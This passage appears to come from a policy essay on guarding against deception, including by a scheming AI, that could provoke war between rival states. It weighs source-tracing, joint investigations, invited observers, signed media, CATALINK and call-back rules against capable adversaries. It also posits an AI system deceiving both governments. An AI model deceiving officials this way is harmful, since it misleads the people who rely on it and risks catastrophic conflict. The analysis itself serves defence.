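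Governments could require officials to trace each important claim in AI-assisted intelligence to its source before anyone uses force. Someone other than the analyst would open the original intercept or photograph, record what the system had read, and check whether two apparently separate reports shared a source. These checks would very likely have exposed the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship's cargo well before aircraft took off. They would also have revealed that the early Niger reports all rested on one foreign service's story. But tracing does not reveal omissions like those in the NSA's Gulf of Tonkin reports, so reviewers would also have to sample what the system ignored.

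### Showing instead of telling

Rivals could also investigate an incident together. When a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022, early reports blamed Russia. Poland and its allies compared the wreckage with radar data, and within a day they thought the cause was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. But these countries already trusted each other. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation of the Indian missile that landed there earlier that year, and India investigated alone.

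In 1960, Schelling suggested a quicker method, keeping observers ready whom a country could invite during a crisis to see its forces and report home. He thought this could help after "mischief by a third party", because each government could show that it was not preparing to attack. An invitation is better evidence than a denial, which in the earlier example lowered an estimate from 60% to only about 59%. Suppose a government planning an attack would open its missile bases to observers 10% of the time and an innocent one 70% of the time. An invitation would then lower a 60% estimate that the government is planning an attack to about 18%. However, observers could also help an enemy find its targets.

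The danger would continue for a time after the lie was exposed. Both sides might have their forces on high alert, and neither would want to stand down first. Schelling recommended working out beforehand how they could stand down together.

The table tests the proposals against three kinds of capable adversary.

| Measure | Holds valid credentials | Reads the channel | Deceives both sides at once |
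|---|---|---|---|
| Signed media | Fails, because the fake carries a real signature | Makes no difference | Helps a little, if each side can show genuine footage |
| CATALINK | Fails, unless an operator sends a distress code | The adversary can fit its lies to the conversation but not alter it | Helps, if the two sides compare what they have heard |
| Call-back rule | Works, unless the adversary also controls the other end | The adversary can prepare for the call | Exposes messages that neither side sent, but not forged intercepts |
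| Shared investigation | Works, because wreckage needs no password | The adversary learns which evidence to fake or destroy | Probably the best protection, but slow |
| Tracing intelligence to its source | Fails, if the adversary planted the source | The adversary learns which sources analysts trust | Helps each side separately |

If a third party deceived both governments, each could sincerely believe that the other was about to attack. Even a perfectly secure hotline would then carry sincere but false accusations in both directions. These could make matters worse, but the governments might also notice that their accusations matched and suspect that someone had deceived them both. To find out, they would have to show each other some of their intelligence, which rivals are very reluctant to do, though they might be more willing if the alternative was nuclear war.

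### Which are worth having anyway?

Nearly all of these measures would also help against human deceivers. A call-back would probably have stopped the man who rang Zardari, and an independent call to Kyiv might have stopped the pranksters who fooled OpenAI. Tracing intelligence and requiring two people for an alert would also catch honest mistakes, which are far more common than plots. These rules require little beyond staff time, so governments have good reason to adopt them even if they think a scheming AI is a remote danger.

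Persuading governments to adopt CATALINK is harder, because it needs rivals to cooperate. It would still be cheap by military standards. Its designers estimate that the first prototype of the device would cost $10–12 million. It could also be useful after an earthquake or a severed cable. Signed media already has commercial uses, so governments would mainly have to adopt it for their own footage.

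The AI threat adds one requirement, which is that the systems that give advice must be separate from the systems that check it. No single AI system should summarise the intelligence, draft the hotline question and translate the reply. Using separate staff and machines would also limit what a corrupt official or a hacker could do.

Every check takes time, and delay is dangerous when the warning is real. Forces that can survive a first strike make the delay safer, as Schelling argued. Staff also need to practise the checks under pressure, since Pakistan had a sensible procedure in 2008 but did not follow it on the night it was needed.
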